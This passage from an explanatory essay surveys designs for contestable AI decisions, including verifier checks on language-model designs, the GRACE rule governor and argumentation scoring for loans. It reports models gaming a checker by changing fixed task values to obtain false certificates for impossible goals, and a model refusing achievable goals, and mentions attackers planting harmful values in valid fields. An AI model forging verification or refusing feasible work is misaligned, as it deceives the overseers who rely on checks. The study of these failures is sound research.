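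A system can also guarantee that it records every step and every change to its rules. Seck uses a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short string computed from the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

H is the same kind of function that cryptographic commitments use. If an employee alters an old entry, its string and all later strings no longer match. But the bank could recompute the entire chain, so someone outside the bank needs to keep a recent string to check against. The chain also preserves any entry that was false when it was recorded.

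Xu and colleagues distinguish such guarantees from qualities of the model itself, such as reasoning ability and factual accuracy, which remain probabilistic however much they improve. Some requirements also lie outside the model's reasoning. An outside service may fail mid-task, a budget may allow only five dollars for a task, or a regulator may want proof that a particular check took place. A model that writes "I have verified the applicant's identity" has only produced more text, so a separate program has to run the check and record it. Xu and colleagues compare a model that enforces its own rules to a brilliant lawyer who drafts a contract and then judges every dispute about it.

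The checking program is still a component, and it can have bugs. It can also ask the wrong question.

### Forging a certificate

Vyas and Stoev (2026), in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, tested what makes such a check trustworthy. A language model proposed designs in five fields, including drone rotors, strands of DNA and electrical filters. Software without machine learning then calculated whether each design obeyed the relevant equations and certified those that did. When a design failed, the software reported which requirement it had missed and by how much, and the model could revise its proposal or conclude that the goal was impossible. For each field, Vyas and Stoev wrote ten goals that a design could meet and five that none could.

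One impossible goal concerned two black holes or similar objects orbiting each other, with masses fixed at 36 and 29 times that of the Sun. The task was to verify that their chirp mass, a quantity astronomers calculate from the two masses, was 50. The formula is

M = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

and it gives 28.1 for these masses, so the right response is to refuse. One version of the checker asked the model to supply both masses and the claimed result. The model could change a mass that the task had fixed, submit a pair whose chirp mass really was 50, and get a certificate. The calculation was correct, but it described a different pair of objects.

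The other version read the masses from the task and calculated the result itself. The model could make the open design choices, but it could not change a fixed quantity or supply the value under test.

Vyas and Stoev tested this kind of forgery on three astrophysics goals, five times each. With the checker that accepted the model's values, Gemini 2.5 Flash obtained false certificates in 10 of 15 runs at its least random setting. The table lists the conditions in which they tested both checkers.

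| Test | False certificates when the model supplies the value | False certificates when software derives it |
|---|---|---|
| Three astrophysics goals, more random output | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Three astrophysics goals, with a bug put back into the software | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All 25 impossible goals, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| All 25 impossible goals, Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

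In the close-up tests, the checker that accepted the model's values issued 19 false certificates in 45 runs. That rate is high partly because Vyas and Stoev chose the field in which forgery is easiest. Across all five fields, the rate was 8% for Gemini and 4% for Llama. The runs were also not fully independent, because Vyas and Stoev report that repeated runs at the least random setting took identical steps. The 10 forgeries in 15 runs may therefore be little more evidence than one forgery on each of two goals out of three.

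If the model has no way to enter a mass, it can't enter a false one, so zero forgeries in 80 runs confirm only that the programmers implemented that restriction correctly. The more important result is that forgeries occurred even with a checker whose equations were right.

The loop of proposals and checks also made the models more useful. Without the software, each model produced valid designs for 26 of the 50 achievable goals. With it, Gemini produced certified designs for 44 and Llama for 33. Llama failed mostly because it never resubmitted the design after receiving the correction, though it sometimes restated the right value in prose. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, forged nothing on the 25 impossible goals, but it wasn't useful either because it reached no conclusion on any of them.

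Letting the model give up only partly solved the problem. Without the software, Gemini produced designs for 7 of the impossible goals, and these designs met the equations when Vyas and Stoev checked them afterwards. When the prompt allowed it to answer "impossible", that number fell to 2, but Gemini also refused 4 goals that it could have achieved.

### From physics to people

The same mistake is easy to make in lending. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, and an applicant pays €1,350 a month out of €3,000, or 45%. If the checking program gets the ratio from a language model, the model could return 38% and the program would approve the loan. A program that reads both figures from the file and divides them would get 45% and refuse the loan.

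But these experiments concern engineering, where the software can use published equations. Even there, as Vyas and Stoev point out, a certificate shows only that a design satisfies the equations, and a certified drug formulation could still fail in a laboratory. No equation can determine whether 40% is a fair limit. Vyas and Stoev wrote the goals themselves, their employer funded the work, and outsiders have yet to test the method on their own goals.

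Seck reports a small test closer to decisions about people, using 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to authorise treatment. Seck's system has separate steps for tasks such as finding evidence, checking criteria and challenging the conclusion, and it decides whether a person must review the result before it takes effect. Seck reports that it made 10 correct decisions, compared with 6 and 5 for two standard ways of prompting a language model. Those two methods each made five or six errors that would have taken effect without being flagged for human review, while Seck's system sent its errors to a reviewer first.

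Eleven cases chosen by the system's only author can't establish much. Seck's summary also mentions two cases that the system got wrong, which seems inconsistent with a score of 10. The value of catching errors depends on how many correct decisions also went to a reviewer, because a system that referred every case would let no error through either. Seck also reports that the simpler methods tended to grant appeals whether or not the patient met the criteria. An insurer would want to catch such errors, but the patients would have no reason to contest them.

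### Will better models make this unnecessary?

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) proposes a separate layer to govern what an AI system optimises. It concedes that systems trained on human deliberation may acquire reasoning that looks wise without this layer, but still argues for the layer as a guarantee that the reasoning holds up in unfamiliar situations. It does not yet report any measurements of whether the layer works.

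Xu and colleagues reply that this confuses a capable model with a system whose limits hold no matter what the model does. They support their reply with argument rather than test results, and it is more convincing for some properties than for others. No improvement in reasoning would let a model prove to an outsider that nobody had edited its log, so the case for separate records seems secure. A spending limit is similar, because a bank gains nothing by relying on the model to stay within the limit when a few lines of code can stop the payment.

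The reply is weaker when applied to the reasons given for a decision. Suppose a future model's explanations were faithful in 999 cases out of 1,000. A loan applicant might well prefer an almost certainly accurate explanation of a subtle judgement to a guaranteed accurate explanation of a crude one. But the bank would still have to establish that figure and check it again for each new version of the model. If it decided 100,000 applications a year, about 100 people would also get a false explanation, and no one could tell from the letters which ones. For loan refusals, that may be a good reason to insist on an architecture in which the displayed reasons determine the decision, though it plainly isn't for film recommendations.

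A model's capability and the system's structure also have different effects. In Vyas and Stoev's experiments, the better model got more designs certified, but the way the parts were connected prevented forgeries with both models. A bank that adopts a better model therefore does not need to remove the check.

### What the structure costs

Extra steps take time, which Xu and colleagues call an "abstraction tax". In their hypothetical example, a 50-millisecond check and 10 milliseconds of logging add 15% to a request that takes 400 milliseconds. A loan applicant would not notice such a delay. They also suggest that organisations spread the work over time by first recording what the system does, then adding checks where it fails, and leaving more elaborate controls until later. Jahn and colleagues say they still have to measure the loss of performance and the extra computation.

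Formal rules can also be cruder than the judgement they replace. A bank that writes "refuse if payments exceed 40% of income" has to decide whether income includes a partner's wages, irregular bonuses or a loan from a parent. A flexible model might handle an unusual household sensibly, but the rule would treat it like any other unless somebody had foreseen it. However, an applicant can object to a stated definition of income, and a change to it would help later applicants too.

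Systems built this way may also leave more cases undecided. Vyas and Stoev found that a model sometimes stalled when it had to use the stricter check, and they consider this the right trade because "silence is recoverable, a forged certificate is not". That is true when designing an electrical filter, because an engineer can try again, but a claimant waiting for a housing benefit may lose her home. In decisions about people, an undecided case has to go to a person with the time and authority to decide it, and the organisation should count that person's wages as part of the system's cost.

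### Facts that nobody guarantees

The most serious objection is that these guarantees cover only how the system reasons from its facts, and those facts usually come from a learned component. A network might classify an applicant's income as unstable based on her bank statements. The architecture then ensures that the system applies the rule about unstable incomes correctly, but not that the classification is correct. Jahn and colleagues face the same problem, because their system has to infer the morally relevant facts from its observations before it can reason about them.

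Errors add up quickly. Suppose a language model extracts ten facts from each file and gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all ten right in about 82% of files (0.98¹⁰). In the other 18%, the system correctly applies its rules to at least one false fact.

Checking the format of the data doesn't solve this. Xu and colleagues require the model to fill in fixed fields instead of issuing commands, which prevents some attacks outright, but they acknowledge that an attacker could still trick the model into putting a harmful value into a valid field. They also propose checking the content. That works if software can compare the value with a reliable record, but for free text the checker may be another language model, whose results are again probabilistic. They suggest sending a case to a person whenever such a checker's confidence falls below a set level. The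 woman's case would probably not be sent, since a model could read the stranger's default on her file with complete confidence.

Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. A bank, for example, might choose a poor rule, code a good rule incorrectly, run a system that breaks the rule, or miss the breach when it reviews the logs. A mandatory check on the system's actions protects the bank only against breaches of the rule as coded.

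### Linking claims to evidence

Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, tries to extend the guarantee further back, to the claims themselves. A language model drafts the argument for a decision as a graph and not as free text. The graph's nodes include claims, the rules that apply to them, pieces of evidence, and assumptions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Before the system saves the graph in the official record, a program without any machine learning checks five things:

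1. Every claim has a link to at least one piece of evidence, or a label marking it as an assumption that a person must approve.
2. All the evidence comes from an authorised kind of source.
3. The graph contains every step that the rules require, such as a check of the applicant's identity.
4. No two claims directly contradict each other unless the graph shows the conflict openly.
5. Every part that the model wrote has a record of the model's version, the prompt, the documents it retrieved and any changes a person made.

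If a check fails, the program lists the faults, and the model or a person revises the graph. A model can still invent a claim while drafting, but a claim without evidence can't enter the record unless a person approves it as an assumption.

For the woman at the bank, the claim "The applicant has defaulted on a loan" would link to an entry in her credit file. The credit bureau is an authorised source, so the graph would pass all five checks and the refusal would stand. But the link would lead her, or a reviewer, to the entry with its date and creditor, and she could show that the debt isn't hers. The graph makes the false claim easy to find and contest, but doesn't stop it from being made.

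The first two checks establish that a claim links to an authorised document, but not that the document supports the claim. A model could write "The applicant's income is unstable" and link it to twelve identical payslips. This resembles the problem with the checker that let a model supply the value being verified, because here the model supplies the judgement that the evidence is relevant. Repeated rejection and revision could worsen the problem if the model learns within a case that attaching any authorised document gets a claim accepted.

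The physics experiments suggest a partial remedy, which is to have software derive claims from the record wherever possible. Software can read twelve monthly payments, calculate how much they vary and apply the bank's definition of an unstable income, so the model cannot misdescribe them. This works for dates, amounts and other structured entries, but not for a caseworker's note that a claimant "seemed evasive".

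Moghaddam supports the design with worked examples but has not tested it on real cases. He acknowledges that turning policies into formal checks may lose some of their context, and that a graph can satisfy every check even if the policy itself is biased or wrong. It is also uncertain how carefully people would review the assumptions before approving them. An employee who has to confirm two hundred a day may start approving them without reading them.

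Even so, separating the facts from the rules makes the remaining uncertainty easier to manage. A bank can't directly measure whether an opaque model refuses people for good reasons, but it can compare the facts that a model extracted from 1,000 files with what careful readers found in them. It can also ask applicants to confirm those facts before it decides, as Huang and Grote recommend for the bank's records. An applicant would find it harder to correct an input such as "poor attitude to debt", because it is an evaluation and no document could prove it wrong. For the guarantee to be meaningful, designers should therefore keep such evaluations out of the inputs and state them as rules that people can dispute.

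## How does a system that reasons from explicit norms work?

When designers write their evaluations down as rules, the rules will sometimes conflict. A therapist should protect a client's privacy and report a serious risk of harm, but occasionally she can't do both. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn and colleagues propose GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment) to handle such conflicts openly. It surrounds an AI agent of almost any design with one component that reasons from written rules and another that stops the agent from breaking them.

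### Rules that give way

GRACE adapts a logic that the philosopher John Horty set out in his 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults*. A default is a rule that holds unless something overrides it. The default X → Y means that the fact X is a normative reason to do Y. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. A reason theory consists of these rules and an order of priority among them. Together with the facts of a situation, it determines what someone ought to do.

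Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, describe a forerunner of GRACE using a robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. If it moves onto a square where a person is standing, that person falls into the river. The robot has two rules, and the rescue rule has priority:

person on the bridge → wait

person drowning → rescue them

To work out which rules bind the robot, the program looks for a set that contains every rule that passes three tests, and no others:

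- The facts trigger the rule.
- Nothing else in the set rules out what it requires.
- No triggered rule of higher priority rules out what it requires.

If somebody is on the bridge and nobody is drowning, only the waiting rule binds. If somebody is also drowning but the robot can help without crossing, both the waiting rule and the rescue rule bind. The case is harder when the person on the bridge blocks the only way to the person in the water. The program then adds the fact that the robot cannot both wait and rescue, the rescue rule defeats the waiting rule, and the robot crosses.

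Without the priority, two sets would pass, one containing only the waiting rule and the other only the rescue rule. The theory would then require the robot to follow one rule or the other, and the program in the 2024 design picks between them at random.

A defeated rule stays in the theory, so it can still help explain a decision. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, give the example of a person who breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. She did the right thing, but the promise still explains why she feels she should apologise. A bank's letter could similarly tell an applicant that her steady job counted in her favour but a recent default outweighed it, so that she knows which judgement to dispute.

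Knoks and Slavkovik also say that reasons explain why an action is right overall, but that explaining why something is a reason at all requires a substantive moral theory, for example about consequences or dignity. A justification from GRACE therefore goes no further than its rules. Such a letter can show that a refusal followed from the rule about recent defaults, but the bank would have to explain separately why recent defaults should count.

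### The three modules and the advisor

An ordinary agent goes straight from its internal state to an action. GRACE replaces this with three steps:

Φ = MM(o)

p = DMM(Φ, o)

a = Guard(p, Φ, o)

Here o is what the system observes, such as a client's message. The Moral Module (MM) identifies the morally relevant facts in o, applies the reason theory and returns Φ, a list of permitted kinds of action. The Decision-Making Module (DMM), which contains the original agent, takes o and Φ and proposes p, the concrete action that best serves the agent's goal within the list. The Guard checks p against Φ and either releases it as the action a or blocks it and sends the DMM back to make another proposal. Each module has its own memory. Only the MM has to use explicit logic, so the agent inside the DMM can be a large neural network.

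The Moral Advisor is an outside authority, such as a person or committee, who reviews the system's actions. If the advisor has no objection, it returns nothing. Otherwise, it names the action it objects to, the kind of action the system should have taken instead, and the reason.

### An objection that changes the rules

Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant based on a language model, and add that they don't endorse the hasty use of AI in psychotherapy. The assistant starts with two rules, and wishes have priority over privacy:

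sensitive data → protect it

explicit wish → follow it

A client writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The Moral Module classifies his location as sensitive data and finds no explicit wish in the message, so its list contains only "protect the location". An effective report to the emergency services would disclose the location, so the Decision-Making Module proposes doing nothing. The Guard confirms that this would not disclose the location. The system therefore does not alert the emergency services, even though every part has worked as designed.

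An advisor who sees this objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The Moral Module then works out which part was at fault. If reporting had been on its list, the fault would lie with the choice of action and with the Guard. Reporting was not on the list, so the module changes its own theory by adding a third rule:

foreseeable harm → report it

It ranks the new rule above every rule that the criticised case triggered, here only the privacy rule. If another client sends the same message the next day, the assistant has to report it.

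The new rule is general, so the correction applies to all later clients. This is global contestation but not local contestation, because the objection doesn't change the decision for the client whose case prompted it. A bank using GRACE could rerun a refused application under the amended theory, but it would have to add that step itself.

### Where people can look and object

The core of GRACE is easy to inspect. An auditor could read the assistant's whole theory, which has three rules and two rankings, and quickly see that wishes and foreseeable harm both outrank privacy. The messages between the modules would show her whether a bad action came from the list, the choice or the check. The justification for any decision consists of the facts the Moral Module recognised, the rules they triggered and the rankings that settled any conflict between those rules.

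The person affected has less access than this suggests. Jahn and colleagues make it optional for the Moral Module to share its justifications, and they describe it sharing them with the Decision-Making Module, so that the agent can learn why certain actions are forbidden. The client sees a justification only if the operator passes it on. Only the advisor can formally object, so the client would first have to persuade the advisor.

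### When the client forbids intervention

If the client adds "please do not intervene in my plan!" to his message, it triggers all three rules. The harm rule defeats the privacy rule, as before. But the assistant can't both report the risk and follow the client's wish, and nobody has ranked the harm rule against the rule about his wishes, because he expressed none in the earlier case. The Moral Module's list therefore permits either action.

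The Decision-Making Module makes the choice. In the paper's example it decides to report, because that best fits its goal of providing good therapy. It might also estimate how likely the client is to hurt himself and whether an intervention would succeed. These are sensible considerations, but the network that weighs them outputs no reasons, so GRACE offers no justification for the hardest decision in its own example. If an operator had trained its agent to keep clients happy with the service, the agent might well choose to respect the client's wish, and the Guard would have to allow it. If the client's family later asked why nobody had called for help, the records would show only that both actions were allowed.

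The random choice in the 2024 design can't favour the operator, but it also ignores how serious the danger is. It would probably be better to alert a clinician on call when unranked rules conflict, since the Moral Module can detect such a conflict exactly, which an ordinary neural network can't do. A program could also list every unranked pair of rules before deployment. The three rules here make three pairs, one of which is unranked. Forty rules would make 780 pairs, and somebody would have to go through them, although many would never conflict.

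The list also oddly omits protecting the client's location, although the assistant could easily do that while following his wish. The harm rule overrides the privacy rule, which remains overridden even if the assistant then decides not to report anything. Taken literally, the theory would let the assistant leave the client alone and pass his location to an advertiser.

An advisor that objects only to wrong choices can settle the conflict between preventing harm and respecting a client's wishes only when the assistant chooses wrongly. If the assistant happens to choose correctly, the advisor returns nothing, and the assistant may decide differently next time. A ranking could also be too broad. If foreseeable harm always outranks a client's wishes, the assistant may report a client who has started smoking again, even though he asked it not to tell anyone.

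Knoks and Slavkovik criticize another system for ranking its values in one fixed order, noting that philosophers generally expect the relative importance of moral factors to vary with the situation. The criticism applies to GRACE too, unless the advisor writes narrower rules, such as one about imminent serious injury. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) mentions another option, a version of Horty's logic in which the priorities themselves depend on reasons and so can change with the context. GRACE uses the simpler, fixed-order version, which is easier to read.

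### When the facts are wrong

*Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (Aijaz, 2024) lists five grounds on which outsiders may challenge a system that makes moral decisions: its ethics, its facts, a lack of explanation, its results in practice, and the lack of any way for people to correct and override it. GRACE's advisor can easily state an objection to the system's ethics, but an objection to its facts is much harder to fit into the required form.

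Suppose the bank uses GRACE with the rule "recorded default → refuse", and the woman with the stranger's default on her file complains. The advisor agrees and reports that the bank should have approved her loan because she has a steady income. Approval was not on the list, so the Moral Module adds the rule "steady income → approve" and ranks it above the rule about defaults. She would get her loan if she applied again, but the mistake in her credit file would also have changed the bank's lending policy, because every applicant with a steady income and a real default would now be approved too.

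A more careful advisor could instead give the reason that the details on the entry don't match the applicant, and ask for the entry to be checked. The resulting rule would help other people whose files contain a stranger's debts, but only if the Moral Module could detect the mismatch. Like any such system, GRACE can't guarantee that it reads its inputs correctly, so a bank would need a separate way to correct facts, which Jahn and colleagues don't describe.

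### Who chooses the advisor?

The advisor is the final authority on the rules, so the choice of advisor matters a great deal. Jahn and colleagues suggest a user, a human overseer, an expert committee, a set of principles from public deliberation, or some mixture of these. They don't say who should appoint the advisor or how anyone could appeal against its judgement.

The choice of advisor would change how the system behaves. If the client in the park were the advisor, he could object to a report by insisting that his wish should have prevailed. The assistant would then stay silent about the next client who asked it to. An employee of the company might never object to a profitable rule. A committee of clinicians seems safer, but it would see only the cases brought to it. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that the advisor usually doesn't know the full situation and may observe different things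 from the agent. They also accept that the theory can be only as good as the feedback.

Advisors may also contradict each other, a problem that Baum and colleagues recognise in their 2024 paper but leave to future research. Under their update rule, it could be serious. Suppose one advisor tells the robot at the bridge that it should have rescued the swimmer, so the rescue rule outranks the waiting rule. The robot obeys the next time, and a second advisor objects that it should have waited. The program now also ranks the waiting rule above the rescue rule, but keeps the earlier ranking. Each rule defeats the other, and the only set that passes the tests is the empty one. The robot then has no duty in the situation both advisors cared about, and may carry on delivering its package. A program could easily detect such a loop, but people would still have to decide which advisor was right.

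### Matching actions to rules

Moral rules concern kinds of action, such as reporting a risk, but software carries out concrete actions, such as dialling a number, so the Guard has to connect the two. In the therapy example, the Decision-Making Module proposes a call, and the Guard can reject it if the number doesn't belong to an emergency service.

That check is among the easiest. "Protect the location" is harder to check, because the assistant could reveal where the client is by mentioning the lake and the bandstand without naming the park. A single action may also be too little to judge by. Dialling the right number counts as reporting only if the assistant goes on to describe the danger, so the Guard has to judge an action by what will probably follow it. Jahn and colleagues want to generate the checks automatically from rules written in temporal logic, but they have yet to work out how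 to express the kinds of action in that logic.

The Guard's formula also needs to be stricter. An action passes if it fits at least one permitted kind. This works when the listed kinds are alternatives, but if two duties apply together, an action could pass by fulfilling one while violating the other. The 2024 design instead requires an action to fit every duty in the chosen set.

The Guard is closely related to shielding, a technique for preventing harm by software agents that learn through trial and error. A pre-shield removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. A post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if necessary. GRACE combines the two, since the list narrows the agent's options and the Guard then checks the agent's choice.

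Dargasz points out that shields suit prohibitions better than tasks. A shield can block a robot from pushing somebody off a bridge because the push happens at a definite moment. But suppose the people in the river are stranded and in no danger of drowning. A robot that keeps delivering packages never definitely fails to rescue them, because it might still rescue them later, and a shield that only blocks forbidden actions can't force it to act. Organisations can often avoid this problem by setting a deadline. If a benefits office has to answer every claim within 30 days, software can detect the failure on day 31.

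### What the prototypes showed

Dargasz built a working version of the bridge robot for a master's thesis. It moves around a simulated grid where people cross bridges and sometimes fall into the water. The robot starts with no moral rules. A program acting as the advisor corrects the robot when it neglects a duty and gives the reason, ranking the rescue of people above the safety of others on the bridge. One neural network learns to deliver packages, another learns to reach people in the water quickly, and a third predicts which move is most likely to push somebody off the bridge, so that the shield can block it.

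In the first experiments, according to Dargasz, the robot learned sound moral reasoning from the feedback and acted on the duties it inferred. The experiments also exposed limitations in the architecture and implementation. The robot had only two rules and one ranking to learn. Its advisor was a program with a fixed theory, so it never contradicted itself, though human advisors might. The simulation also gave the robot direct information about whether somebody was on the bridge or in the water, so it did not have to recognise morally relevant facts itself. The prototype shows that the parts can work together, but those that depend on human judgement or on interpreting messy evidence remain largely untested.

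Dargasz calls the shield "highly prototypical". It assumes that at most one move in any position is dangerous, which would be false if the robot stood on a bridge between two people. The layouts in the experiments excluded such positions.

A less obvious problem is that the program can detect a conflict where none exists, because it treats the rescue network's preferred move as the only one that counts as rescuing. If that move leads to a bridge where somebody is standing, the program finds a conflict between rescuing one person and not pushing the other, even if a second bridge is free. If rescue is ranked higher, the robot could then push somebody into the river unnecessarily. The written rules would be exactly as the advisor wanted, but the learned component that determines what counts as following them would have caused the mistake.

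Jahn and colleagues cite this prototype and a second one for language models as evidence that the approach is feasible, but they report no figures for either. They are developing a complete open-source version and plan to test how reliably agents follow the rules in new situations, whether the system can learn from real human overseers, and how good its justifications are. Until then, the therapy cases only illustrate how GRACE should behave.

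### Checking decisions from outside

An organisation could keep its opaque system unchanged and use explicit norms only when somebody complains. *Contestable Black Boxes*, by Aler Tubella and colleagues, proposes that every contestable system should come with a "compliance contract", a formal statement of the norms that its decisions must satisfy. A complaint then triggers a check of whether the decision satisfied those norms, and nobody has to explain how the system reached the decision.

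One example is Lufthansa, whose automated pricing raised fares by up to 30% immediately after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. When customers complained, the airline at first replied that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The German competition authority rejected this excuse but cleared Lufthansa after examining how the fares were set.

To write a contract for such a system, lawyers and engineers first list the laws that apply. They then turn vague requirements into norms that a computer can test. For the airline, one norm might be that cheaper seats must sell out before more expensive ones go on sale, and another that the price range for a class of seat must stay within 30% of its five-year average for the same route and day. The engineers translate these norms into a formal language, and the organisation discusses the result with its staff and, where possible, with customers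 and regulators.

To check a disputed fare, the airline needs a record of which seats were available, at what prices and when, along with the version of the algorithm it used. If the records are incomplete, it can run the decision again and watch for violations. The same contract could govern every decision in advance, much as GRACE's rules do, but Aler Tubella and colleagues warn that this might be slow and expensive. They suggest that an organisation may prefer to check only contested decisions and pay the penalty when it has broken a norm. That saves money but leaves violations undiscovered if the people affected don't complain.

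A contract also settles some disputes in advance. If the average fare was €100, a fare of €129 complies with the 30% limit. Once the regulator has accepted the contract, proof of compliance is enough to dismiss a complaint that the fare was illegal. A customer who thinks 30% is too generous would have had to say so while the airline was negotiating the contract, probably long before she bought a ticket. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect the method to work best where the regulations are clear, concern the system's own behaviour and depend little on the outside world.

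The woman at the bank would win under a contract that required every default to match the applicant's date of birth as well as her name. If the contract required only that the bank refuse applicants whose estimated risk exceeds 10%, the check would show that the bank had complied.

Algocate, a 2021 prototype by Henin and Le Métayer, lets a person challenge an algorithm's decision. It treats the decision as justified only if there is a norm independent of the algorithm and evidence that the norm applies to the case. They tried it on credit decisions, where requiring an independent norm prevents a bank from defending its model by pointing to the model's own output. But Algocate faces the same difficulty, because somebody has to supply the norms, and if they are incomplete, a person can have a good objection that none of them covers. A complete set of norms for lending would have to cover mistaken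 identities, unusual incomes and circumstances that nobody at the bank has yet encountered.

GRACE doesn't need a complete set of rules at the start, because the advisor can add one whenever a case reveals a gap. But the person in that case bears the consequences of the missing rule. In the therapy example, the assistant learns to report foreseeable harm only after it has failed to help a client in danger. Where a first failure could be that serious, the operator should try to write the most important rules in advance, even though the list will be incomplete.

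## How does a system that decides by weighing arguments work?

Ranked rules suit conflicts in which one consideration should always win. In lending, a steady job counts in favour of an applicant and a recent default counts against her, but neither should always outweigh the other. Researchers in computational argumentation handle such cases by writing each consideration as an argument, giving it a number, and using a fixed rule to calculate the decision from the numbers.

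These systems mostly use a structure called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. It consists of a set of arguments, a list of which arguments attack which, a list of which support which, and a base score between 0 and 1 for every argument. The base score is an argument's strength before the other arguments are considered. No argument may both attack and support the same target.

### The loan as a graph

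Suppose the bank draws such a graph for the woman with a stranger's default on her file. (The arguments and scores are invented.) "Grant the loan" has a base score of 0.5. "She has a steady job" (0.6) supports it, while "She has a default on record" (0.7) and "The loan is large for her income" (0.5) attack it. The bank lends if the final strength of "Grant the loan" is above 0.5.

A popular rule for calculating that strength is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate, which Rago and colleagues published in 2016. It first combines all the attackers of an argument into one number, and does the same for the supporters. If their strengths are v₁ to vₙ, the combined strength is

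1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

or 0 if there are none. Two attackers are therefore stronger together than either is alone, but can never exceed 1. Then the rule adjusts the base score b, using the combined attack a and the combined support s:

strength = b − b × (a − s), if the attack is at least as strong

strength = b + (1 − b) × (s − a), if the support is stronger

For the loan, the combined attack is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 and the support is 0.6. The strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.6) = 0.375, so the bank refuses.

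The woman now adds an argument of her own, "That record is another person's", which attacks the argument about the default. A reviewer who has seen her evidence gives it 0.9. The calculation runs again from the bottom of the graph:

1. The default argument falls to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.07.
2. The combined attack on the loan falls to 1 − 0.93 × 0.5 = 0.535.
3. The support of 0.6 is now stronger, so the loan rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.535) = 0.5325.

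The bank grants the loan. She did not have to argue about the loan as a whole or know anything about the bank's other reasons. But if the reviewer had given her argument 0.7 instead of 0.9, the loan would have ended at 0.4975 and the bank would have refused it again.

### A different rule, a different decision

DF-QuAD is only one of many such rules. According to *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026), most of them work in the same two steps, combining the attackers and supporters and then adjusting the base score, but they use different formulas. The main rival to DF-QuAD is called quadratic energy. It adds up the strengths of the supporters and subtracts those of the attackers to get a number E, then moves the base score down (if E is negative) or up (if E is positive) by the fraction

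E² / (1 + E²)

of the distance to 0 or 1.

With the same graph and the same scores, quadratic energy gives the loan 0.37 at first. The woman's rebuttal then lowers the default argument only to 0.39, which raises the loan to 0.46, so the bank still refuses her. Even a rebuttal with the maximum score of 1 would raise the loan only to 0.47, because under this rule a single attacker can at most halve the strength of the argument it attacks.

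If the bank deleted the default argument instead of letting her attack it, quadratic energy would give the loan 0.505 and she would get it. Deleting it seems the right way to treat a proven mistake under either rule. A stranger's default is no reason to refuse her, but a bank that leaves the argument in the graph at 0.39 still counts it against her.

DF-QuAD has its own fault, which is that extra support sometimes has no effect. If the argument about the size of the loan had a score of 1, the combined attack would be 1 whatever the other attackers were, and the loan would score 0.3 both before and after her rebuttal. Under quadratic energy, its score would rise from 0.23 to 0.31. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) says that both rules are monotonic, meaning that extra support never lowers a score, but that only quadratic energy is strictly monotonic.

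In tests on large sets of questions, the choice between the two rules changed overall accuracy by at most five percentage points. But it can still change the decision for an applicant whose case falls near the threshold. A bank could also try several rules and keep the one that refused her, so it should choose the rule in advance and publish it.

### Letting a language model write the arguments

For decades, people had to build these graphs by hand. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason the method saw limited practical use. Language models can now write the arguments. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that does this for claims that are either true or false. The model first writes one short argument for the claim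 and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes one for and one against each of those, which makes seven arguments including the claim. The model then rates each argument between 0% and 100% in response to a separate prompt. The system uses DF-QuAD, not the language model, to calculate the strength of the claim, and labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

They tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, which covered common misconceptions, multi-step general knowledge and medical exam questions. Half the claims in each set were true. They also tested one larger model, GPT-4o, on the medical claims alone. The table shows the accuracy of OpenAI's models with one argument on each side.

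| Claims and model | Direct question | Model's confidence in the claim, no arguments | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, claim starts at the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o mini | 77% | 74% | 66% | 74% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o mini | 74% | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 85% | 82% | 74% | 83% |

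Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as ordinary prompting and adds explanations that match the calculation, which is fair for the last column. But the figures in that column are almost the same as those for the model's bare confidence. When the claim started from a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments could decide, accuracy was five to nine points lower than with the bare confidence. Most of the accuracy seems to come from a starting score for which the model gives no argument.

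An applicant would have good reason to object to such a score. If a language model had started "Grant the loan" at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the woman's successful rebuttal would have raised it only to 0.35. She could see the starting score in the graph, but she would find no stated reason for it that she could challenge.

The system makes it easy to correct a bad argument. In one example, it wrongly labelled a claim false because the model had given an attacking argument a score of 0.9. A user noticed that the argument was fallacious and lowered its score to 0.5, and the label changed to true. Freedman and colleagues also prove that, under DF-QuAD, adding an argument on the claim's side or raising the score of one never lowers the claim's strength. An argument that attacks one of the claim's attackers, like the woman's, counts as being on its side. The proofs guarantee that a challenge won't backfire,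 which nobody can promise about a follow-up message to a chatbot, but the challenge may still leave the decision unchanged.

### Arguments from documents

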